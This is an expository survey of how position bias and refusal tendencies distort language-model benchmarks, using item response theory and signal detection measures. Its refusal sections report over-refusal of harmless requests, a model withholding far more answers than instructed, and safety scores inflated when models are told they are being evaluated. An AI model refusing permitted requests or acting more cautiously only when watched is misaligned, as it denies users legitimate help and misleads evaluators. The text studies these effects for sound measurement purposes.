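Each question appeared with its answer options in only one order, but 189 language models answered questions from 14 benchmarks. If one model puts more probability on A than the others do across thousands of unrelated questions, the natural explanation is that it prefers A. The method could still mistake a preference for certain content for a position preference when that content tends to appear in the same position. For example, "all of the above" usually comes last, so a model that favors that answer more than other models do would appear to favor the last position.

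The preference may also be for the letter rather than the position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that removing the letters cut the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's accuracy across positions from 5.5 to 1.0 points, whereas shuffling the letters hardly changed it. They concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* suggests that position matters more for Sonnet 4.6, which avoided the first option about equally whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. LLM-NRM can be fitted without deciding between these explanations because A is always first in its data, but δ therefore combines any preference for the letter with any preference for the position.

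Adding the same number to every option's utility doesn't change the probabilities, so Fei and colleagues require each question's a values to sum to zero, and its c values as well. The δ values and the ρ values of each language model must also sum to zero. A normal prior on θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 fixes the ability scale.

These constraints do not fix the scale of the sharpness s. Doubling every s while halving every a, c and δ leaves every u the same, and the paper states no constraint on the average sharpness. A sharpness of 2 therefore means little on its own, although the ratio between two language models' values can still be informative.

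The other gap matters more for position bias. Suppose all 189 language models share a preference of +1.5 for A and −0.5 for the other letters. The analyst could subtract these amounts from every δ and add them to every question's c values, and every u would again stay the same. The questions would then seem to have unusually attractive first options, and the language models would seem unbiased. These two accounts could differ only through the guessing weight G, which depends on a difficulty calculated from c but not δ. This evidence is indirect and relies on the exact difficulty formula being right. In practice, δ therefore mostly measures how a language model's preference differs from the group average.

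### Fit and rankings

Fei and colleagues tested 64 families of open models, from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6. For questions with 2 to 10 options, they recorded the probability of each option letter as the first token of the answer, with no examples in the prompt and no reasoning. They then hid a fifth of the responses at a time and predicted them from the rest. The table shows how often each version predicted the language model's preferred option, and the log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are better.

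| Measurement model | Preferred option predicted | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bock's model, fitted to option probabilities | 65.7% | 0.939 |
| Bock's model, fitted to preferred options | 67.0% | 0.917 |
| Full LLM-NRM | 70.7% | 0.818 |
| LLM-NRM without position preference | 70.6% | 0.819 |
| LLM-NRM without sharpness | 70.4% | 0.820 |
| LLM-NRM without guessing | 70.5% | 0.820 |

Together, the three additions clearly improve prediction, but any two of them achieve nearly the whole gain, so they seem largely interchangeable. This is unsurprising for position preference and guessing, since the ρ values are position preferences too. The tiny loss from removing δ therefore doesn't prove that position bias is small. The overlap also makes it risky to interpret a single δ or ρ value as a separate habit. The paper does not report the position preferences or sharpness values it recovered for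 individual language models.

Fei and colleagues compared the rankings of 48 of the language models with those on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.92 for LLM-NRM's ability estimates and 0.87 for raw accuracy. Bock's model did worse than raw accuracy, at 0.77 or 0.83 depending on the data used to fit it. Information from wrong answers seems to improve the ranking only when the psychometric model also accounts for differences in answering style. The comparison did not include versions of LLM-NRM with individual terms removed, so the improvement over raw accuracy can't be attributed to the position preference term in particular.

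A larger study, *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), analysed the right and wrong answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Its item response model estimates how much better or worse each language model does when the correct answer is, for instance, "A" or "Yes". Excluding this effect from the scores moved the median language model by 61 places in the ranking. Two language models that differed by only 14 correct answers ended up 717 places apart.

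Some of these effects are obviously artifacts. On one task with 250 yes/no questions, a model called BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, the same result as always answering "Yes". In other cases, questions that share an answer may also share content, and the adjustment could then remove real ability. Luo and colleagues tested their approach on 17 language models by comparing its ranking with one based on the probability of the full option text, shown without letters. The correlation fell from 0.98 before the adjustment to 0.88 after it, so removing a bias estimate does not necessarily bring a ranking closer to the one a different format would give.

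### Showing the options in several orders

The most direct alternative is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities that each option receives. Four options have 24 possible orders, so using all of them takes 24 calls to the language model per question. Evaluators usually rotate the options instead, which takes four calls and puts every option in every position once. Rotation assumes that an option's position has much the same effect regardless of which options are next to it.

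Averaging does not recover the unbiased probabilities exactly. In the invented question with the preference for A, the correct answer averages 44% over the four rotations, compared with 55% without the bias. This is still the highest average of the four answers, so the language model gets the question right. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging over rotations flattened the probabilities.

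Averaging the *scores* from the four orders is a different procedure, and it changes little on a balanced benchmark. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 scored between 60.9% and 74.2% on MMLU, depending on the position of the correct answer. Its four scores averaged 67.2%, the same as its score in the original order, where the correct answers were already spread over the four letters. Moving the correct answer reveals the bias, but the average still includes the errors it causes.

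### Estimating the preference and removing it

PriDe, a method Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, rotates the options for only a small sample of questions. It averages each letter's log-probability over a question's rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so content affects all the letters equally, and any difference between the averages is a preference for certain letters. PriDe converts these averages into probabilities, called the prior, and then averages the priors over the sample. For the remaining questions, it divides each letter's probability by its averaged prior and rescales the results to sum to 1.

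In the invented example, the prior is 71% for A and about 10% for each of the other letters. Dividing the biased probabilities (65%, 24%, 5% and 5%) by the prior and rescaling gives back 20%, 55%, 12% and 12%. The recovery is exact because PriDe and the utility equation both assume that position and content contribute separately to the log-probability. Because PriDe relies on moving the options, it can also detect a preference that all language models share.

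With a 5% sample, PriDe needs 15% more calls than an ordinary test. It also assumes the preference found in the sample applies to the remaining questions. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, with slight losses of accuracy when the subjects were very different. The gaps Li and colleagues measured suggest that an evaluator should at least estimate a new prior for each prompt format and language.

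RBCorr, the correction by Bhatt and Ivanova, needs no extra calls, but the evaluator has to know the answers to its balanced calibration set of about 100 questions. The correction assumes that the options at each letter are equally attractive on average, so it treats any difference in average log-probability between letters as bias. An answer that always comes last, such as "All of the above", would break this assumption, but rotating the options would not.

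RBCorr helped much more with yes/no questions than with four-option ones. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 29 points on a set of yes/no reading questions. On the four subject areas of MMLU, it changed the accuracy of that model and its instruction-tuned version by −0.7 to +0.3 points. In Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison on four older Llama 2 models, RBCorr reduced the unevenness across answer letters by 35–78% and PriDe reduced it by 41–76%.

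| Method | Calls for 1,000 four-option questions | What it needs | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging all orders | 24,000 | Probabilities or repeated answers | Position effects even out over all the orders |
| Averaging rotations | 4,000 | Probabilities or repeated answers | Position effects don't depend on neighbouring options |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1,150 | Probabilities or repeated answers | The preference is the same on all questions |
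| RBCorr | 1,000 | Probabilities and about 100 known answers | Options at each letter are equally attractive on average |
| LLM-NRM | 1,000 per language model | Probabilities from many language models | Each preference is constant, and content is unrelated to position |

OpenAI did not release GPT-3.5's probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers per prompt to estimate them, which would cancel out the computing time PriDe saves. Nowak and colleagues avoid needing the probabilities by replacing the option letters with identical dashes and asking for the full text of the answer, which a small program matches to the closest option. Their method adds about 3% to the computing time and reduced the variance in accuracy across option orders to about a third of its original value. It works less well when the prompt's examples reveal a pattern; some models still scored around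 50% on the nonsense questions.

PriDe could also fill the main gap in LLM-NRM by revealing a position preference common to all the language models. When an option moves, its c value moves with it while δ stays at the position, so rotating the options on even a small share of the questions would reveal such a preference. Rotating them on 5% of the questions would again add only 15% to the number of calls.

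## Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses 95% of harmful requests may be good at recognising them, or it may refuse almost everything. Evaluators can tell which by also testing it on harmless requests that look harmful, such as the programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" A general habit of refusing raises the refusal rate on both kinds of request, while recognising harm raises it only on the harmful ones. The harmless requests matter because stronger safety training can lead models to refuse more of them, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes.

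### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory converts the two refusal rates into a sensitivity and a criterion. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a *hit*, and refusing a safe one counts as a *false alarm*. The model refuses when the evidence that a request is unsafe exceeds a threshold, which is the criterion. The theory assumes that this evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across requests, with the same spread for safe and unsafe requests but a higher average for unsafe ones.

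With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion p into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.05) = −1.645.

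The formulas follow from the two bell curves. Suppose the average evidence is 0 for safe requests and d′ for unsafe requests, and the threshold is t. The share of safe requests above the threshold gives z(FA) = −t, and the share of unsafe requests above it gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves d′. The formula for c gives t − d′/2, which is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the model is biased towards refusing, and a positive c means it is biased towards complying.

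The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 95% | 5% | 1.645 | −1.645 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Q | 95% | 90% | 1.645 | 1.282 | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| R | 99.6% | 26% | 2.645 | −0.645 | 3.29 | −1.00 |

P and Q have the same hit rate, but Q refuses harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. R has the same sensitivity as P but refuses more readily. A test with only harmful requests would rank R first, with P and Q tied.

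Any pair of rates between 0 and 1 yields a d′ and a c, so one pair cannot show whether the two bell curves have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that checking this requires graded ratings instead of yes/no responses. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved.

### Rates of 0 and 1

If a model refuses every unsafe request, its hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. A model that refuses all 50 unsafe requests gets a corrected hit rate of 50.5/51 = 0.990, for which z is 2.33. Advocates of the correction apply it to every rate, even when none is extreme.

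When models make few errors, their corrected d′ scores are hard to compare across tests of different lengths, because the score depends on the number of requests. A model that makes no mistakes scores 3.6 on a test with 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, but 6.0 on one with 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) simulated observers with known d′. The log-linear correction always underestimated d′, but it was usually less biased than the common method of adjusting only rates of exactly 0 or 1. Both corrections did worst with few trials and extreme criteria. With 100 trials, a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, adjusting only rates of 0 or 1 gave an average estimate of 0.56. A prompt that makes a model refuse nearly everything could therefore seem to lower the model's sensitivity when it has only shifted the criterion.

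### System prompts and the willingness to refuse

A *system prompt* contains instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the system prompt while keeping the users' requests fixed. Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The unsafe requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from XSTest, which also supplied safe requests that look dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

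The system prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on sufficient evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- distrusting instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

The system prompts in each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"), explicit prompts stated when it applied, and prompts with a fallback also told the model what to do in other or doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 system prompts across all families.

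A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into six categories without access to the request or the system prompt. Only plain refusals counted as refusals in the signal-detection analysis. A response that declined a harmful request and suggested a safe alternative therefore counted as a miss, even though the model had identified the danger. The automated labels were also unreliable for such responses. One person labelled 105 responses from the three proprietary models. The automated labels matched 18 of the 21 responses this person labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help.

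Clearer prompts lowered the criterion and left sensitivity almost unchanged. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average d′ and c, so they describe a typical model and are not observed rates.

| System prompt | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
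| Explicit with fallback | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

The differences in c were statistically significant, but those in d′ were not. If d′ had stayed at 2.36, the last row would show 79% and 6.1%, so the shift in criterion accounts for most of the change.

An evaluator who measured only refusals of harmful requests would have concluded that clearer prompts make models better at spotting harm. The overall refusal rate, which rose from 14.5% to 16.5% and then 17.4%, would have been even less informative because it covered all the responses, including those to a third benchmark about conflicting instructions.

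It is less certain that clarity itself caused the shift. In most families, including the one that favours direct answers, the fallback prompts added an instruction to refuse requests that were clearly harmful or had no safe version. Models may have become more willing to refuse because these prompts mentioned refusing.

The prompt families also affected the criterion more than sensitivity. Average c was 0.30 for prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 for prompts that prioritised answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusing prompts. Sensitivity (d′) varied by at least 0.21, from 2.25 for the evidence prompts to 2.46 for the answering prompts. A change in c moves z(H) and z(FA) by its full size, but a change in d′ moves each by only half its size, so a difference of 0.21 in d′ has a smaller effect than the difference of 0.25 in c. The effects on d′ also differed in direction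 from model to model.

The next table gives the share of variation that each factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Each share is calculated separately, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Factor | Share for d′ | Share for c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model answered | 91% | 94% |
| Family of system prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of system prompt | 1% | 19% |

Sensitivity (d′) therefore depended mainly on the model. It ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the proprietary models' values come from far fewer requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the analysis to the same 28 requests for all 13 models, the d′ values changed, but the prompts still affected c more than d′.

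Jury research has found a similar pattern. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

New model versions can change both quantities at once. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the same formulas to AI agents, treating declining to act as the response of interest. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c rose from 0.13 to 0.47, so the newer model distinguished the cases better but was also more inclined to act. These values imply that the model declined 66% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 71%, and 9% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 21%. The first rate alone would wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse at distinguishing the two kinds of task. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, by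 contrast, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ barely changed.

Some training data seems to improve discrimination itself. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that adding harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording to the training data reduced both unsafe responses and refusals of safe requests, compared with training on refusals alone. Adding general examples of compliance as well reduced unnecessary refusals further but raised the rate of unsafe responses, as a shift in criterion would.

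### Refusal strictness across benchmarks

Researchers can use item response models to compare many language models and find out which tests measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark, counting the response that the benchmark rewards as correct: refusing on tests of harmful requests, answering on OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) and being truthful on TruthfulQA. This gave each language model one ability estimate per benchmark. A factor analysis of the 134 language models with complete data then grouped the benchmarks whose ability estimates varied together.

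| Factor | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The three factors explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. Ability on HarmBench correlated strongly with ability on SORRY-Bench (0.89), and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

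Signal detection theory offers an explanation. The formulas for d′ and c give

harmful requests refused: z(H) = d′/2 − c

harmless requests answered: z(1 − FA) = d′/2 + c

If models differed mainly in sensitivity, those that did well on harmful requests would also do well on harmless ones, and the correlation would be positive. Differences in criterion make it negative. Reversing the sign in the calculation that Meyer and colleagues used for agreement bias gives the criterion's share of the systematic variance as (1 − ρ)/2, or roughly 85% for correlations around −0.7. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes that sensitivity and criterion are unrelated across models and treats abilities from different benchmarks as z-scores from one test.

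A high "ability" on a test of harmful requests can therefore mean little more than a readiness to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed this with a system prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every request, the median model's estimated ability on HarmBench rose by 1.69 on the log-odds scale. A model that becomes more cautious on every request produces much the same answer pattern as a model with more of the trait, so a statistical check for unusual patterns flagged only 35% of these runs, compared with at least 90% when models were cautious only on selected requests.

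Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard raises a related problem, because stricter models tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the third. A subset of 25 items reproduced the ranking of models on this average with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score. They regard the reversed version as more coherent. It is, as a measure of strictness, but strictness is mostly the criterion. In the two equations above, adding the unreversed scores cancels c and leaves d′, just as balanced items cancel agreement bias in a questionnaire. An evaluator who wants to measure sensitivity should therefore leave OR-Bench-Hard as it is and give harmful and harmless requests equal weight. The original average still reflects some of the criterion because it includes two benchmarks of harmful requests and only one of harmless requests.

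Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors. Among individual benchmarks, however, ability on AHB, which tests whether unusual writing styles get harmful requests past a model, had a correlation of −0.56 with ability on TruthfulQA.

The contextual-harm factor has weaker support. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two factors, because some statistical criteria supported two and others three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching answers for set phrases. The factor may therefore reflect the scoring method instead of a trait, which would make it a different kind of response artifact.

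Fitting an item response model by itself adds little to a safety score. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed six benchmarks and found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between ability estimates and raw scores. They emphasise that the estimates still separate models whose raw scores are close to 100%. Converting raw scores to log-odds would provide much of the same separation, since 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to log-odds of 3.1 and 6.9.

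### Several traits within one benchmark

The studies above give each model a single ability on HarmBench. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether one trait is enough. They began with four datasets from the public leaderboard HELM Safety that all seem to measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

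HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them with different item response models. The best model with a single trait had a log-loss of 0.322. Giving each kind of request its own trait lowered it to 0.258, and using seven traits based on subject matter, such as cybercrime or harassment, lowered it to 0.255. One trait is clearly too few, but the right number is still uncertain.

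The copyright items seem to be the main reason a single score loses information. The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, so a single score for the remaining items would lose some information, but much less than one that included copyright.

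Mixing these traits can also distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on estimated refusal ability, then looked for items that one group still passed more often. They found 13 such items when they matched on a single score and only one when they matched on separate scores for the three kinds of request. They caution that the separate scores may have absorbed real differences between the developers, because the scores came from the same items.

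### When a refusal tendency is an artifact

Stewart and colleagues describe refusal of harmful requests as a disposition that training instils. Even so, an evaluator testing caution may want to exclude the criterion, the model's threshold for refusing, from the score. Someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise harmful requests should measure sensitivity and treat the criterion as an artifact. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs a score that includes the criterion, because it partly determines how often the chatbot will refuse their requests.

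A strong lean towards refusing or complying is not necessarily a fault, because the best criterion depends on how common unsafe requests are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Under the equal-spread assumption, total cost is lowest when

c = ln(R)/d′

where R is the number of safe requests times the cost of refusing one, divided by the number of unsafe requests times the cost of answering one.

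Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and the model has P's sensitivity of 3.29. If answering an unsafe request is 10 times as bad as refusing a safe one, R is 9.9 and the best c is 0.70. The model should then refuse 83% of unsafe requests and 1% of safe ones. If answering an unsafe request is 1,000 times as bad, the best c is −0.70, and the model should refuse 99% of unsafe requests and 17% of safe ones. Different system prompts could make the same model suit both situations.

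Refusal counts may be the wrong measure if the aim is to prevent harm. *Safety for Whom?* scores refusals and unsafe content separately because a response can be safe without being a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth's safe-help category contains many such responses.

A disposition also has to be stable, and the evidence for stability is mixed. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, most of the variation in the criterion c came from differences between models, but each model's criterion also changed with the system prompt. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how readily 27 models accept actions. Models that accepted more destructive actions also accepted more slight overshoots on other questions, with a correlation of 0.88. However, the criterion from this test did not consistently predict the criterion on other benchmarks, and its correlation with the criterion on one of them, When2Call, was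 −0.01. A model's readiness to refuse or act can therefore be consistent within one kind of task but be a poor predictor of its readiness in another.

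## Testing whether sensitivity and criterion move separately

The formulas for d′ and c turn any pair of response rates into two numbers, whether or not signal detection theory describes the model that produced them. One way to check whether the theory applies is to test for selective influence. Reordering the answer options, or telling a model that most of the cases are harmless, does not help it tell one case from another, so if the theory is right, either manipulation should change the criterion but not sensitivity.

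Yes/no answers are often too coarse for this test. A model that answers "no" to two requests may have given "yes" a probability of 2% on one and 40% on the other. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" (−3.9 and −0.4) preserve that difference. They are a form of *graded evidence*, a number for each case that measures how strongly the model leans towards one answer.

### ROC curves and unequal spreads

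With graded evidence, an evaluator can apply any threshold to the same data and calculate the resulting hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Changing the criterion moves the model along its curve, while changing its sensitivity moves the curve itself. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen signal case, such as an unsafe request, has more evidence than a randomly chosen noise case, such as a safe one. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every signal case has more evidence than every noise case.

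Applying the z function to both rates gives the *z-ROC*, which is a straight line if both kinds of evidence follow bell curves. Suppose the evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for noise cases, and mean m and standard deviation σ for signal cases. A threshold t gives z(FA) = −t and z(H) = (m − t)/σ, so

z(H) = m/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA)

The slope, 1/σ, is the spread of the noise cases divided by the spread of the signal cases. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, which the simple d′ assumes. The table shows d′ when m = 2 and σ = 2, which gives a slope of 0.5.

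| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Simple d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 93% | 84% | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Only the threshold differs between the rows, yet d′ quadruples. An alternative measure that allows for unequal spreads is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

where s is the slope. It equals 1.26 in every row, which is also √2 × z(AUC) for this curve's AUC of 0.81.

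Unequal spreads could affect the system-prompt results for refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that c was 0.15 lower with the fallback prompts than with the vague ones, while d′ was 0.05 higher. If the slope for refusals were 0.6, the drop in c would by itself have lowered d′ by about 0.08, so the prompts could have improved sensitivity slightly more than the rise in d′ indicates. Refusal counts alone aren't enough to estimate the slope.

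### Do log-odds behave like evidence?

Log-odds might be a looser preference score that happens to predict accuracy, rather than the noisy evidence that signal detection theory assumes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using simple image tasks such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast. Repeating an image would have produced the same output, so they created noise by varying irrelevant details, such as a shape's exact position, while holding the difficulty constant.

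If log-odds are a readout of the evidence, they should rise steadily as an image favours one answer more strongly. Among equally difficult images, a larger lead for the chosen answer should also mean higher accuracy. When the model is right, that lead should grow as images get easier. The most demanding prediction is that the lead should shrink as images get easier when the model is wrong. On an easy image, the evidence usually lies far on the correct side of the threshold, so a mistake requires enough noise to push it across, and it will usually land only just past the threshold.

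Qwen 2.5 7B met all these predictions. On the contrast task, the slope relating the lead to the strength of the image was +8.08 for correct answers and −1.11 for errors. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3 12B had a flat error slope on the contrast task. The researchers excluded one task for Gemma 4 12B because its accuracy was near chance. The pattern also held when Qwen compared the populations of two cities, although its accuracy was only 61.8%.

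It held only partly for questions about blurred scenes containing several objects. The log-odds still predicted accuracy, but the lead did not shrink on errors as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is not evidence against their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no exact prediction to test. Their argument is reasonable, but the best evidence is still limited to simple comparisons, which are very different from judging whether a request is harmful.

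In a follow-up on the contrast task, a model had to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were correct. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct. The log-odds ranked the answers well, but the model's threshold was far stricter than the instruction required.

These tests cannot show that log-odds equal the true odds of being correct, because any rescaling that preserves their order would give much the same patterns. This matters for claims about how far the log-odds should move, but not for ROC curves, which depend only on how the evidence ranks the cases.

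### Stated base rates

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested selective influence by asking models to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and telling them how common each kind was. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. He tested six open-weight base models, which had learned mainly to predict text and had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the versions of them post-trained as assistants.

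Laubrock used the log-odds of answering "AI" rather than "human" as the evidence and calculated d′ from the AUC, so d′ did not depend on any one threshold. The key manipulation was a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated. Comparing the 20% and 80% conditions for each combination of model version, set of texts and order of answer options gave 72 comparisons. Of these, 14 were unsaturated. In the other 58, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text in at least one condition, which left little or no room to measure a shift in c.

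| | All 72 comparisons | 14 unsaturated comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion changed reliably | 42 | 14 |
| Interval for the change in d′ excluded zero | 28 | 3 |
| Average size of the change in d′ | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If the stated base rate had no effect on sensitivity, about 4 of the 72 intervals should exclude zero by chance. More than that did, so strict independence fails. But the changes in d′ had no consistent direction, while c moved by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards "AI". The order of the answer options also mainly affected the criterion, moving c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

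An approximate separation is good enough for large effects but not for small ones. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, only about twice the change that reordering the options could cause. Laubrock therefore averaged d′ over both orders and compared model versions only on identical prompts.

Raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of every text. The base models added between 0.18 and 1.40, and each added nearly the same amount to every text. Five of the six post-trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied considerably from text to text. A pure change in criterion would shift all texts equally, so it cannot fully explain the post-trained models' results.

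Part of this overreaction occurred because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. In standard deviations of each model's own log-odds, the shift was 2.0 to 5.3 for the post-trained models and 0.9 to 3.3 for the base models. Wording also affected the shift. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

### What a model represents and what it answers

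A model can have the information to tell two kinds of case apart even when its answers show a low d′. Laubrock tested for this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. The probes separated AI texts from human ones with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. On the same plain prompt, the post-trained models' answers had d′ values between −1.01 and 0.68.

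A negative d′ means that human texts received more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. A response bias cannot cause this, because it adds the same amount to every text and so doesn't change their order. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. An evaluator who saw only these binary answers would have missed the reversal and found little besides an extreme bias.

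Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models separated true from false statements perfectly, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After developers fine-tuned it on example conversations, d′ rose to 4.54, the test's maximum, as the model's answers began to use information that the base model already represented.

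Probes can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. A classifier based on word frequencies also separated the chats better than the typical probe did (d′ = 1.73). The signs of AI writing differ between types of text, so a probe trained on newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order. A model that relied on the same signs for every type of text could do well on newspapers and worse than chance on chats.

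Laubrock produced this result by adding 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training. The model's d′ was then 2.18 on the newspaper segments and −0.58 on the chats, compared with −0.06 and −0.21 after training with random labels. Sensitivity therefore describes how well a model's answers to a particular question separate a particular set of cases. It can change greatly while the information in the model's representation of the text stays almost the same.

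### Temperature

*Temperature*, the inverse of the sharpness in LLM-NRM, controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Changing it seems like a way to make a model more or less cautious without changing what it knows. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) therefore predicted in advance that moderate changes in temperature would move the criterion but not sensitivity.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. The analysis treated correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise, and its evidence variable was the *normalised log-probability*, the average log-probability per token of the model's answer. Temperature changed both the criterion (c) and sensitivity (AUC). For the Llama 3 base model on one set of questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and increased the AUC from 0.75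 to 0.86. Accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range, so the higher AUC did not come from better knowledge.

This happens because temperature changes the answers themselves. In an experiment with people, a reward for saying "yes" doesn't change the picture on the screen. A model at a high temperature writes different answers, and the added mistakes probably include many unlikely words, which makes them easy to separate from correct answers. The result therefore shows that temperature is an unsuitable manipulation, not that signal detection theory fails for language models.

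In this study, an instruction to answer conservatively moved the criterion, c, by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, so it did not change the criterion alone. A prompt that changes the criterion for refusing may not change it for factual answers.

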